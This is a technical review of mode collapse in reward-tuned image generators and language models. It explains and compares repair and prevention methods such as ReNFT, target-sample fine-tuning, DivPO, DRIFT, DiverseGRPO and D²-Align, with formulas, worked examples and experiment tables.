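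Clustering the samples and using each prompt's highest similarity to any cluster solves this, giving 0.16 for the wedding portrait and 0.06 for the bicycle. The PickScore and GenEval hubs in ReNFT each looked like a single cluster, so the average was probably adequate for both.

### What active learning found about unusual examples

Researchers ran into similar problems in active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples a model learns from next. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight selection methods on four datasets, using five models that answer questions about pictures. The methods rarely did better than random selection and sometimes did worse.

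To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues recorded the probability a model assigned to the correct answer to each training question over repeated passes through the data. In the main dataset, this probability stayed low for 25 to 30 per cent of the questions. Many of these questions required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car, or required reading text in the picture. The selection methods tended to pick these questions because the model was uncertain about them or because they differed from earlier examples, but the model could not learn to answer them.

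Removing the half of the pool that was hardest to learn from made active selection two to three times as efficient as random selection, and removing less of the pool helped less. This is strong evidence that the unlearnable questions caused the failure, but they can't be filtered out in advance this way, because Karamcheti and colleagues had to train on the whole pool to identify them. More recent work on preference tuning still needs a random baseline, as the inconsistent gains reported by Oh and colleagues show.

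Whether unusual examples help may also depend on the total number of examples the model can learn from. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue that typical examples are better when the budget is small and atypical ones when it is large. In their simplest model, 80 per cent of the data is easy and 20 per cent is hard. After x examples, the error is e^(−x) on easy data and e^(−0.1x) on hard data. With m examples drawn in those proportions, one more easy example reduces the overall error at a rate of 0.8e^(−0.8m), and one more hard example at a rate of 0.02e^(−0.02m). Easy examples help more until m reaches about 4.7, in the model's arbitrary units, and hard ones help more after that.

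Hacohen and colleagues' practical method, TypiClust, groups the data into clusters and takes an example from the densest part of each. With ten labelled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it helped a model reach 93.2 per cent accuracy, which they report as a 39.4 per cent improvement over random selection. A follow-up, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), instead took the most atypical examples. This beat random selection when the labelling budget was large, though other methods did better. The paper also proposes a test for which kind of strategy suits a given budget.

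It is unclear which side of this divide repair falls on. Fifty steps with 48 prompts each amount to only 2,400 prompt uses, which is a small budget. But the model can already generate images, and a reward model can score as many of them as needed, whereas these experiments started with few labels.

Typicality and the anti-hub score may also conflict less than they seem to, because typicality depends on how many similar prompts there are, while the anti-hub score depends on distance from the default output. A developer can therefore look for prompts that are far from the hub but have many similar prompts in the bank. DRIFT, a training method for image generators, uses a similarly cautious approach for outputs, keeping samples whose rewards are concentrated.

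### Safer selection rules

The most direct protection is a quality filter. A language model can check whether each prompt describes something a picture could show, and a person can review a sample of the rejected prompts. This review matters because unusual but sound prompts are the easiest to reject by mistake. If the filter wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 970 sound prompts in the earlier illustration, it removes about 48, as many as a whole selection contains, and most of them could come from the tail.

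A density floor removes prompts that have no close neighbours. One version measures the distance from each prompt to its tenth nearest neighbour in the bank and drops the 5 per cent with the largest distances. This is safer than dropping prompts with a low N_k, because hubness can reduce N_k to zero even for sound prompts. *scikit-hubness* (2019) describes free software for measuring and reducing hubness.

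The similarities for this step should come from an encoder trained to compare texts with each other. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that the CLIP and SigLIP losses only compare texts with images, so they do not directly train the similarity between two prompts.

A density floor cannot replace the quality filter, because bad prompts can also form clusters. The unlearnable questions that Karamcheti and colleagues found formed clusters, and so would 30 prompts containing the same leftover template. The floor also excludes rare but reasonable requests, which may be unacceptable if the repair is meant to serve users with unusual needs.

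Developers can also take prompts at random from a wider tail, or mix them with random prompts from the whole pool. In the illustration with 30 broken prompts among 1,000, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule for choosing 48 prompts | Expected broken prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 48 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Random choice from the lowest 200 | 7.2 | 15% |
| Half from the lowest 200, half from the whole pool | 4.3 | 9% |
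| Lowest 48 after a filter that catches 90% of broken prompts | 3 | 6% |
| Random choice from the whole pool | 1.4 | 3% |

A large share of random prompts could weaken the recovery. In ReNFT's control, a model repaired with only random prompts briefly regained variety and then lost it. Bao and colleagues did not test mixtures, and the best proportion is unknown. In this example, the filter has a larger effect than adding random prompts and keeps the selection far from the hub, so it makes sense to apply the filter first and add random prompts only if problems remain.

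Comparing any selection rule with a random-selection control like ReNFT's tests whether the rule helps. The rule-based and random runs should draw on the same filtered pool, preferably with several random seeds. If the control used an unfiltered pool, an advantage for anti-hub selection could come from the filter alone.

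## Repairing a collapsed model by further training

After choosing the repair prompts, a developer needs a training objective to use with them. More training on only the reward the model was tuned on deepens the collapse.

### Why the same reward makes it worse

Fan and colleagues' analysis implies that each further round of training on high-scoring samples has the same effect as lowering β. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a similar loop. The model generates K outputs, a chooser picks one with probability proportional to exp(R), and the next model trains only on the picks. They prove that the average of exp(R) rises in each round by at least

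[(K − 1)/K] × Var(exp(R)) / exp(R_max),

where Var is the variance across the model's outputs and R_max is the highest reward the first model could reach. They also prove that this variance shrinks to zero over many rounds. Training raises the reward by using up the differences between outputs, and a collapsed model has few differences left.

If ten samples for one prompt are all glossy portraits scoring between 0.90 and 0.92, ranking them mostly shows which kind of gloss the reward model scores highest. Bao and colleagues argue that reward differences between equivalent samples reflect the reward model's preferences rather than quality, so training on those differences only sharpens the preferences.

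Retraining a model on selected samples of its own output can skew that output even when the reward seems neutral. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained a generator of small photographs in ten classes. In each round it made 50,000 pictures, and they kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier recognised with high confidence. The selection rule did not refer to class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares drifted apart. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the shares stayed roughly equal, and the reward still rose before levelling off.

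Samples from the original model can serve the same purpose as real photographs. If the picks make up less than 1/K of the training data and the rest comes from the original model, the KL divergence from that model stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many training rounds follow. But unfiltered samples from the original model would bring back the clumsy pictures that tuning had removed. A repair therefore needs alternatives from outside the collapsed model's usual range and a way to reject the bad ones.

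### Two pictures from the same noise

ReNFT creates alternatives by inserting steps from another source into the tuned model's denoising. It works with prompts far from the model's default output, and each training step has the following parts:

1. Draw one initial noise ε for a prompt.
2. Generate a picture by route A, which takes one step with the frozen base model and two with the tuned model, and repeats this block 12 times.
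3. Generate a second picture from the same ε by route B, which takes two steps with the tuned model and one with the tuned model's prediction for an empty prompt, also 12 times.
4. Score both pictures with the original reward model. The higher-scoring picture is the winner.
5. Reverse some close results if route A has too few winners.
6. Train the adapter towards the winners and away from the losers.

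The two pictures start from the same noise, so any difference between them comes from the inserted steps. Both routes use the tuned model for two thirds of their length, which makes the scores closer, so either picture can score higher. If the base model made one whole picture and the tuned model made the other, the tuned model's picture would usually score higher.

Route A can bring back a composition that the tuned model rarely produces. Route B adds more of the tuned model's default look, so the reward model can penalise that look where it does not suit the prompt.

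Bao and colleagues put the base-model step first in each block so that the tuned model can correct any blur or incomplete objects it leaves. They put the empty-prompt step last so that it acts on a more finished picture. The second reason is weak for the early blocks, since the first empty-prompt step is the third of 36. They did not test other positions.

The guard in step 5 requires at least half of the winners in each group to come from route A. Suppose a group has eight pairs and route A wins three. Route B wins the other five, with reward margins of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. The guard reverses the win with the 0.05 margin, so the model trains towards a picture that scored 0.05 lower than its rival. ReNFT uses the guard with PickScore but not with GenEval, where the tie-break already gives route A a steady share of wins.

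### The pull and push losses

The training loss comes from *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the method that had also produced the collapsed adapters. It adds noise to finished pictures and trains the network on them directly, as in pretraining, without storing the denoising steps. Zheng and colleagues found it 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO.

Let W be the winning picture and L the losing one. Training mixes both with the same noise ξ:

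Wₜ = (1 − t)W + tξ and Lₜ = (1 − t)L + tξ.

Let v be the tuned network's prediction of the direction from picture to noise, and v_ref the prediction of a slightly older copy of the network. The two losses are

pull = ‖v(Wₜ) − (ξ − W)‖²,

push = ‖2v_ref(Lₜ) − v(Lₜ) − (ξ − L)‖²,

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. The pull loss is ordinary flow-matching training on the winner. In the push loss, 2v_ref − v is the mirror image of the prediction: if v moves some distance from v_ref, the mirror image moves the same distance the opposite way. Bringing the mirror image closer to the loser therefore moves the prediction itself away from the loser.

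Each update uses seven noise levels. At t = 1, where the input is pure noise, ReNFT sets ξ to ε, the noise that both pictures came from. Both losses then have the same input, and the prediction that minimises their sum is

v(ε) = v_ref(ε) + (L − W)/2.

The picture the network predicts from pure noise is ε − v(ε), so this adds half of W − L to that picture. Features that W and L share cancel out. If both show a woman's face in the same place but only the loser has a golden glow, the update weakens the glow and leaves the face unchanged. A real update takes only a small step in this direction.

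At the other six levels, ReNFT draws fresh noise and uses it for both pictures. These updates carry the preference over to later stages of denoising. When Bao and colleagues also used fresh noise at t = 1, the reward stayed higher but much less diversity returned. This is likely because fresh noise is unrelated to the two pictures, so the network learns to shift its output in the same way from any starting noise. With ε, it learns that this particular noise should lead to a picture more like W. Using ε at every level made training diverge.

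The method needs both losses. Zheng and colleagues found that without the push loss, the reward crashed almost at once. In *DiffusionART*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a slight difference between the directions a network predicts while generating pictures and those it would learn by adding noise to the finished pictures. Training on winners alone pulls the network towards the second set of directions, whatever the reward, and training on losers alone pushes it away from them. With both losses, the two effects partly cancel.

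### How the repair unfolds

Bao and colleagues repaired collapsed adapters that had been trained for 700 steps on PickScore or 250 on GenEval, using 50 further training steps for each. The repaired models achieved about 99 per cent of the reward reached by continued ordinary training, with 55 to 59 per cent more diversity as measured by DreamSim distance.

Under PickScore, the reward fell unevenly during the repair. Diversity rose quickly, peaked near step 35 and then declined slightly. Before any reversals by the guard, route A won 84 per cent of the pairs against the other route at the start, but fewer than half by about step 20. In a run that continued to step 100, its win rate stayed between 32 and 42 per cent from step 50 onwards.

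Bao and colleagues interpret this as renewed collapse, with the biased pictures winning again. If the two routes had only become alike, the win rate should have settled near 50 per cent, so a rate around 40 per cent supports their interpretation. However, ReNFT ranks the prompts again at every step, and the change of prompts could explain some of the fall.

Diversity kept rising for about 15 steps after route A stopped winning most comparisons, so the raw win rate is a useful early warning. The guarded rate would not reveal the problem, because it stayed between 52 and 62 per cent from step 10 onwards. After step 50, the guard was reversing at least one result in ten, so a growing part of the training favoured pictures that the reward model had scored lower. Bao and colleagues give this as one reason for stopping at 50 steps. A developer could instead save a checkpoint every few steps and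 choose one by its reward and diversity on held-out prompts, which under PickScore might mean stopping near step 35.

Under GenEval, diversity had not peaked by step 50. The reward fell less and diversity rose more than under PickScore. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of pictures that can get full marks under GenEval, which checks only the objects in a picture and not its style or background.

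### What the settings change

Bao and colleagues varied several settings in the PickScore repair, always starting from the same collapsed checkpoint:

| Setting | Effect on reward | Effect on diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step blocks, half of each route from the other source | Collapses | Rises because pictures break down |
| Blocks longer than three steps | Moves towards ordinary reward training | Recovers less |
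| Reference decay 0 | Lowest of the four decays tested | Highest of the four |
| Reference decay 0.1 | Visibly lower than at 0.25 | Higher than at 0.25 |
| Reference decay 0.5 | Rises slightly | Barely improves |
| 12 denoising steps instead of 36 | Drops quickly | Highest of the three lengths tested |
| 24 denoising steps | Marginally lower at the end | Close to the result with 36 |

With two-step blocks, the empty-prompt route produced such poor pictures that route A won nearly every time. The comparisons therefore provided little information, and the repaired model's colours and contrast became abnormal. Its diversity score still rose, so a developer who tracked only diversity would have preferred this setting.

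The reference decay controls how quickly v_ref follows the tuned network. After each step, the new reference weights are

decay × old reference weights + (1 − decay) × current weights.

ReNFT uses a decay of 0.25. Wan and colleagues expand the ordinary DiffusionNFT loss into one term that follows the reward and another, proportional to ‖v − v_ref‖², that pulls the network back towards the reference, a lagging copy of itself. When they generated pictures with the lagging copy but removed it from the loss, the reward still crashed, so the pull towards the reference stabilises training, rather than the use of slightly older samples.

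In a repair, the same pull slows the escape from collapse. At a decay of 0.5, the reference is on average only about one step behind the current weights, so it slows every change rather than tying the model to the collapsed checkpoint. This would explain why diversity barely improved at 0.5, but not why the reward rose. At a decay of 0, the pull is absent at the start of each update, and the model moved furthest, gaining the most diversity and losing the most reward.

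The experiments used only one random seed, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. The full repair was tested with only two rewards, and nobody has published a version for language models. The same settings also increased diversity in the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2 klein, but only under PickScore. Bao and colleagues did not vary the guard's threshold or report a PickScore run without the guard, so its contribution is unknown.

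ReNFT also needs the base weights, which are available when the tuning is stored in an adapter. A developer who has only a fully retrained model, or only access through an interface, cannot run route A. Zhang, Wang and Soh's selective layer restoration also needs the base weights but involves no training.

### Fine-tuning on samples from a target distribution

If a developer can collect examples of the variety that a model should have, they can repair the model by training it to imitate those examples, without using a reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this on survey answers and computer programs.

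The study measures variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If answer a has probability p(a), this is

C(p) = Σ p(a)².

Its inverse, 1/C, is an effective number of answers. The collision ratio R compares the model's distribution q with the target p:

R = C(q)/C(p).

A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion. Here is an invented example with three possible answers:

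| Source | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Collision probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (the target) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Collapsed model | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.82 | 2.14 |
| Over-dispersed model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Model with the wrong favourite | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The metric's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that a model can have a perfect ratio and still give the wrong answers. We therefore also need to measure how well the two distributions match.

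Fine-tuning on a limited sample leaves errors, and these can push the ratio either way. Let b be the average error in the model's probabilities over many training runs. The expected difference in collision probability is

E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance between runs + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a)b(a).

The first two terms are never negative, so they push towards collapse, but the third can have either sign. Suppose people split 70 to 30 between two answers and the model always splits evenly. The model's errors are −0.2 and +0.2, the second term is 0.08 and the third is −0.16, so its collision probability is 0.08 too low. To check this, the study trained 10,000 small networks on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities, and found both collapse and over-dispersion.

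The study also proves that

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q).

The divergence in this bound is the forward KL divergence from the target to the model, which supervised fine-tuning reduces. A model close enough to the target must therefore have nearly the right amount of variety. The bound is of little use for long outputs, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 500-token program has a total divergence of 5, and the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible difference.

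For the survey experiment, four small chat models learned from people's answers to the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group, such as people of a certain age, sex and region, and asked a multiple-choice question. The study compared the model's probabilities for the options with the answers of at least 60 people from that group. The table gives the median collision ratios:

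| Model | General Social Survey, before | Election Studies, before | World Values Survey, before | All three, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.42 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.92 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.99–1.02 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 1.61 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 1.00–1.01 |

Every median was within 10 per cent of 1 beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, although the final column used all the training data, up to 4.7 million answers. Smaller sets could make a model worse. The smaller Qwen model started near 1 on the General Social Survey and rose as high as 2.22 with small training sets before recovering with larger ones. A developer with a few hundred examples should therefore check whether training has improved the model.

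The models also learned which answers people gave. The median total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the models' distribution of answers match people's, fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. When the study compared the models only with respondents left out of training, the final ratios were still close to 1, at 1.01 to 1.05. But the training data included other people's answers to the same questions, so these results do not show that variety would return on new questions, let alone on requests for jokes or stories.

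In the programming experiment, the same models were trained on accepted Python solutions from CodeNet, a collection of contest submissions. Complete programs are rarely identical, so the study replaced exact matches with a similarity score. Each program is converted into a tree that represents its structure. The similarity of two programs is 1 − e/n, where e is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other and n is the total number of nodes in both trees. Two programs with 34-node trees that differ by two edits have a similarity of 1 − 2/68, or 0.97.

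On problems that could be scored both before and after fine-tuning, the two Gemma models fell from 1.04 and 1.64 to 0.97. The two Qwen models started over-dispersed, at 0.74 and 0.84, and rose to 0.92 and 1.00. This evidence is weaker than that from the surveys because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore have been mistakes. Before fine-tuning, only 13.5 per cent of one Qwen model's programs were valid.

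### A result that seems to disagree

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found that fine-tuning on the World Values Survey made models' answers much less varied. They trained six models on 24,324 answers from 14 countries and had each model answer as people from different countries before and after training. Their score for how much these answers differed ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 before training and from 3.9 to 10.0 after, compared with 37.9 for real respondents.

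The difference probably comes mostly from the sampling. Zhang, Xu and Zhang set the temperature to 0, so a model always gave its most probable answer. If 40 per cent of people in every country choose the same option and no other option is as popular, a model with exactly the right probabilities would choose that option every time and score zero for variety. The collision ratio uses the probabilities themselves, so the same model would get a perfect score of 1.

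Sampling from the six models at temperature 1 would show whether their probabilities had also narrowed. Until someone does that, the result is best read as a warning that always picking the most probable answer discards variety, even when fine-tuning has restored the right probabilities.

### Choosing between a reward and target data

ReNFT suits developers who have a reward model but no examples of the variety they want. Few developers have thousands of pictures by different people for the same prompt. The drawback is that ReNFT has no target for variety, so the developer has to judge how much is enough from the outputs and the reward lost.

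Fine-tuning on target samples has a natural stopping point, when the collision ratio is 1 and the distributions closely match. It needs neither a reward model nor the base weights. But the samples have to come from the population that the model should match, and they determine its quality as well as its variety. A chatbot trained on ordinary people's stories would learn to write stories roughly as well as those people do. Further preference tuning could reduce the model's variety again.

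Some tasks require a particular distribution. For example, a model that simulates a fair die should give each number one time in six. Repairing a model for such tasks requires either target data or a stated target. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which trains models to sample from distributions they state, points out that restoring diversity in general is no substitute for matching the target.

Where human examples are lacking, base-model samples that pass a quality threshold could serve as the fine-tuning target. The variety would come from the same source as in ReNFT's route A, but the threshold would replace the reward contest. Neither study tested this combination.

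## Keeping diversity in a new training run: samples, rewards and objectives

A team that still has the base model and the resources for another tuning run can try to prevent collapse instead of repairing it. The methods change the samples the model learns from, the reward those samples receive, or the objective that balances reward against other terms.

### Choosing which samples to train on

DPO usually learns from the best and worst of several answers to a prompt, which teaches the model about quality but not about variety. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss and changes how the pair is chosen:

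1. Sample many answers to a prompt and score them with the reward model.
2. Put answers near the top of the score range in one pool and answers near the bottom in another. A setting ρ fixes how much of the range each pool covers.
3. Train towards the most unusual answer in the top pool and away from the most commonplace answer in the bottom pool.

Here is an invented example with scores from 0.10 to 0.20. At ρ = 30 per cent, the top pool starts at 0.17 and the bottom pool ends at 0.13:

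| Coffee joke | Score | Share of the model's jokes | Role in DPO | Role in DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee that got mugged | 0.20 | 70% | Preferred | Not used |
| A barista's unfiltered memoir | 0.18 | 3% | Not used | Preferred |
| A stock pun on "espresso" | 0.12 | 20% | Not used | Rejected |
| A rambling anecdote | 0.10 | 2% | Rejected | Not used |

At ρ = 0, DivPO is the same as DPO. At 50 per cent, every answer belongs to a pool.

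Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of how unusual an answer is: its low probability under the model, the rarity of its words among the other answers, and a rating from another language model. The probability takes almost no extra computation. But each additional token lowers it, so on long texts this measure would favour longer answers unless one divides the log-probability by the number of tokens.

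They tested DivPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that named so many of its random personas Astrid. Each persona had a first name, a city and an occupation, and any correctly formatted persona earned the same reward. Both pools therefore contained all the valid personas, and training favoured rare ones over common ones. Some extra pairs set a valid persona against an invalid one to preserve the format. The table shows the number of different values per attribute, divided by the number of valid personas among 10,000 attempts. The DivPO rows use word frequency, and "online" means that the model generated new personas throughout training:

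| Training | Different values | Valid personas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The original model's percentage overstates its diversity, because a smaller set of personas contains proportionally fewer repeats. The model produced about 1,100 different values per attribute from 4,551 valid personas, while DPO produced about 2,000 from 9,925. The drop from 24.1 to 20.4 per cent is therefore weak evidence that ordinary DPO narrowed the output. Online DPO clearly narrowed it, producing about 850 different values, while online DivPO produced about 5,400.

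A second task asked for five words that might appear in a story with a given title. At ρ = 30 per cent, DivPO's word lists were 74.6 per cent more diverse than DPO's, and their reward was 6.4 per cent lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and 11 of the lists included "witness". The DivPO lists contained 58 different words and had the same average reward.

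The advantage was smaller in full stories. When the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from each list, the paragraphs from the DivPO lists had 15 per cent more distinct words than those from the DPO lists, and a 2 per cent lower reward. In this test, more varied ideas led to somewhat more varied stories, but the model that wrote them had not been trained with DivPO.

The main drawback of DivPO is the amount of sampling it requires. The word-list experiment involved generating and scoring 100 answers for each of 5,000 training prompts. Online training needs fresh samples throughout, but it produced more varied personas than training on a fixed set.

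### Why dropping outliers can protect diversity

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DRIFT, a method for image generators that appears to do the opposite of DivPO. For each prompt, DRIFT generates twice as many pictures as it needs and keeps the half that are most alike. To choose them, it measures the distance between each pair of pictures with DreamSim, finds the picture whose nearest neighbours are closest to it, and keeps that picture and those neighbours.

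The selection does not use the reward. Liu and colleagues call it reward-concentrated sampling because, in their experiments, groups of similar pictures had less varied rewards and a higher average reward than groups of dissimilar ones.

This can protect diversity because GRPO bases each picture's training signal on how its reward compares with the rest of the group. It subtracts the group's average reward from the picture's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven pictures score 0.50 and an eighth scores 0.90. The eighth gets a signal of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, so the update moves the model towards one picture and away from seven acceptable ones. If the eight scores are instead spread evenly between 0.47 and 0.53, the strongest signal is about +1.5, and four pictures get positive signals.

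An unusual composition that the reward model scores low would normally get a large negative signal, and training would suppress it. DRIFT also leaves these low-scoring outliers out of the update, so training doesn't suppress them directly.

Training on the most crowded cluster also does not necessarily make that cluster more common. The training signals in a group add up to zero, so in a simple model with a separate score for every picture, the update raises some scores within the cluster, lowers others by the same total, and leaves the scores of all other pictures unchanged. The pictures in the cluster probably share a composition, so the reward mostly favors some details over others. A real network shares its weights across pictures, so the separation between the cluster and other pictures is only approximate.

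DivPO can safely favour unusual answers because it first checks that they score well, and because each preference pair has the same form however extreme the scores are.

The best test of DRIFT's selection compared two runs that each generated 16 pictures per prompt. One trained on all 16, and the other trained on the 8 that DRIFT selected. Training on the selected pictures raised the DreamSim distance from 0.468 to 0.582 and the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.536 to 0.730. Both runs generated the same number of candidates, so generating more does not explain the gain. Selecting dissimilar pictures did worse than selecting similar ones, as the explanation predicts.

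Selection added 28 per cent to the training time, nearly all of it for generating and embedding the extra pictures. Liu and colleagues ran these tests only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old and small generator, with PickScore as the reward and the names of 45 animals as training prompts. A prompt such as "rat" specifies almost nothing beyond the animal, and the benefit may be smaller on more detailed prompts.

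### Paying for rare pictures

A more direct approach is to add variety to the reward. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, a separate team from the one behind DRIFT, start from a model of how modes compete during training. If mode k has share w_k and average reward r_k, and r is the average reward over all modes, then

rate of change of w_k = w_k (r_k − r).

Modes with above-average rewards grow until only the best one is left, even if its lead is tiny.

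DiverseGRPO counters this by sorting the pictures for each prompt into clusters, again using DreamSim distances, and paying more for pictures in small clusters. For a picture in a cluster of n_k out of N, the new reward is

quality + b √(N/n_k),

where b is the weight of the bonus. Suppose 16 pictures form clusters of 12, 3 and 1. The factor √(N/n_k) is then 1.15 in the largest cluster, 2.31 in the middle one and 4 for the single picture.

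Adding this bonus to the model of competing modes allows several to coexist. Since n_k/N is roughly the mode's share, w_k, the bonus is roughly b/√w_k, which grows as a mode becomes rare. The shares stop changing when every mode has the same total reward, including the bonus. If two modes differ in quality by 0.1 and there is no bonus, the better one's share rises to 100%. The split is about 84 to 16 at b = 0.07, and about 55 to 45 at b = 0.7, the value used in the experiments.

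The same calculation shows the danger of a large bonus. At b = 0.7, a mode whose quality is a full point lower would still make up about 16 per cent of the output. PickScore values in the DiverseGRPO experiments were around 0.88, so a good picture and a mediocre one probably differed by far less than a point. Applied literally, the formula would score almost any rare picture above almost any common one, and broken pictures are often rare. A developer should therefore put quality and bonus on comparable scales before adding them.

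If the number of clusters is fixed in advance, clustering will divide even sixteen near-identical pictures into groups, and the method will reward the smallest group for a trivial difference.

DiverseGRPO also changes the penalty for leaving the base model. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps accounted for about 66 per cent of the variety between pictures. The usual KL penalty at each step is

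(squared distance between the two models' predictions) / (2σ²Δt),

where σ sets the amount of random noise at that step and Δt is the step's length. Since σ is largest at the start, the penalty is weakest exactly where the composition takes shape. DiverseGRPO removes σ²Δt from the formula for the first four steps and drops the penalty afterwards, so the model can still learn to improve details.

With both changes, DreamSim distance was 14 to 19 per cent higher than with Flow-GRPO in three combinations of generator and reward model, and image quality was about the same. But the Flow-GRPO runs had no KL penalty, because Liu and colleagues found that the penalty slowed learning too much for a direct comparison. Their experiments therefore do not show whether DiverseGRPO beats an ordinary KL penalty.

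The DRIFT experiments help to fill this gap. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, they included GRPO with a KL penalty as well as DiverseGRPO:

| Method | DreamSim distance | Share of the base model's range covered | Reward (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 | 100% | 0.173 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 7% | 0.735 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 8% | 0.741 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 13% | 0.859 |
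| DRIFT | 0.469 | 17% | 0.913 |

DiverseGRPO produced more variety and higher reward than the ordinary penalty, although the comparison used only one value of β, 0.001. All the tuned models still covered less than a fifth of the base model's range, so these methods reduced collapse but did not prevent it.

### DRIFT's diversity reward

The DRIFT results in the table come from the full method, which selects similar pictures and makes two other changes. It adds a little random noise to the prompt embedding during training, and it rewards each picture for its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group. To avoid the problem of scale, DRIFT converts quality and diversity into separate GRPO signals before adding them, with a weight of 0.5 to 0.6 on diversity. It also caps the diversity reward so that one strange picture cannot dominate.

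Liu and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the increase over GRPO at similar levels of reward. CLIP distance is the more independent measure, since DRIFT uses DreamSim in training:

| Part of DRIFT | DreamSim distance | CLIP distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the prompt | +9% | +15% | +3% |
| Selection of similar pictures | +24% | +29% | +8% |
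| Diversity reward | +50% | +29% | +22% |
| All three | +84% | +87% | +31% |

The diversity reward increased diversity twice as much as selection did when measured with DreamSim, but equally when measured with CLIP. Some of its advantage may therefore come from training on the same DreamSim distance used in the test. Its larger effect on the Vendi score suggests that this doesn't explain the whole advantage.

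Liu and colleagues' diversity reward changes what training aims for, although they present a proof that it leaves the best possible model unchanged. They define the reward at each denoising step as the change in diversity, and a classic theorem shows that rewards of this form do not affect which behaviour is optimal. In a process that ends, however, the theorem requires the quantity to have a fixed value at the end. Here the final value is the diversity of the finished picture, which differs between pictures, and the step rewards add up to it. Suppose one picture has a quality of 0.80 and a diversity of 0.1, and another has 0.75 and 0.3. With a weight of 0.5 on diversity, the totals are 0.85 and 0.90, so the second picture ranks higher despite its lower quality. A developer should choose the weight with this effect in mind.

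DRIFT's lead also depends on the test. With 200 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its DreamSim distance under PickScore was 0.459, compared with 0.449 for GARDO, another method meant to preserve diversity. DRIFT's reward was clearly higher, at 0.935 against 0.844.

### Correcting a bias in the reward model

Bonuses for variety don't correct the reward model's biases. If the model overrates glossy images, the glossy version of every composition still scores too high. Chen and colleagues found this bias in HPS-v2.1 and try to correct it with a method called D²-Align.

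HPS-v2.1 scores a picture by the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the prompt's. D²-Align adds one learned vector v to the embedding of every prompt. The training has two stages:

1. Freeze the generator, let it produce pictures, and adjust v until the corrected reward for those pictures is as high as possible.
2. Freeze v and tune the generator on the corrected reward.

The correction first forms two embeddings, e₊ from e + v and e₋ from e − v, where e is the prompt's original embedding, and rescales both to length 1. It then moves from e₋ through e₊ and beyond:

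corrected embedding = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5.

If v is small and we ignore the rescaling, this equals e + 2v. The corrected reward is then roughly the old reward plus a bonus for pictures whose embeddings point in the direction of v.

There is no obvious reason for this direction to represent the reward model's bias, because the first stage uses no human judgements about which features are overdone. It finds whatever shift makes the untuned generator's pictures score well. The method plausibly works because v describes what those pictures have in common, so the corrected reward is higher for pictures that still look like the base model's. This would discourage gloss, along with other departures from the base model's style.

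D²-Align raised the HPS-v2.1 reward of FLUX.1 Dev from 0.310 to 0.343 and slightly improved all four measures of variety on DivGenBench. In a separate test with 100 prompts, 20 evaluators chose D²-Align's pictures as the best of five 48 per cent of the time. But the generator trained for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, and a short run has less time to collapse. SRPO, which also trained for 20 steps, kept its faces and styles varied too.

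Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by adding the learned vector to DanceGRPO and leaving its other settings alone. This restored every measure of variety to at least the level of untuned FLUX. Accuracy on GenEval recovered from 0.522 to 0.641, close to FLUX's 0.663. However, the HPS-v2.1 reward rose only to 0.319, a gain 18 per cent as large as DanceGRPO achieved without the vector.

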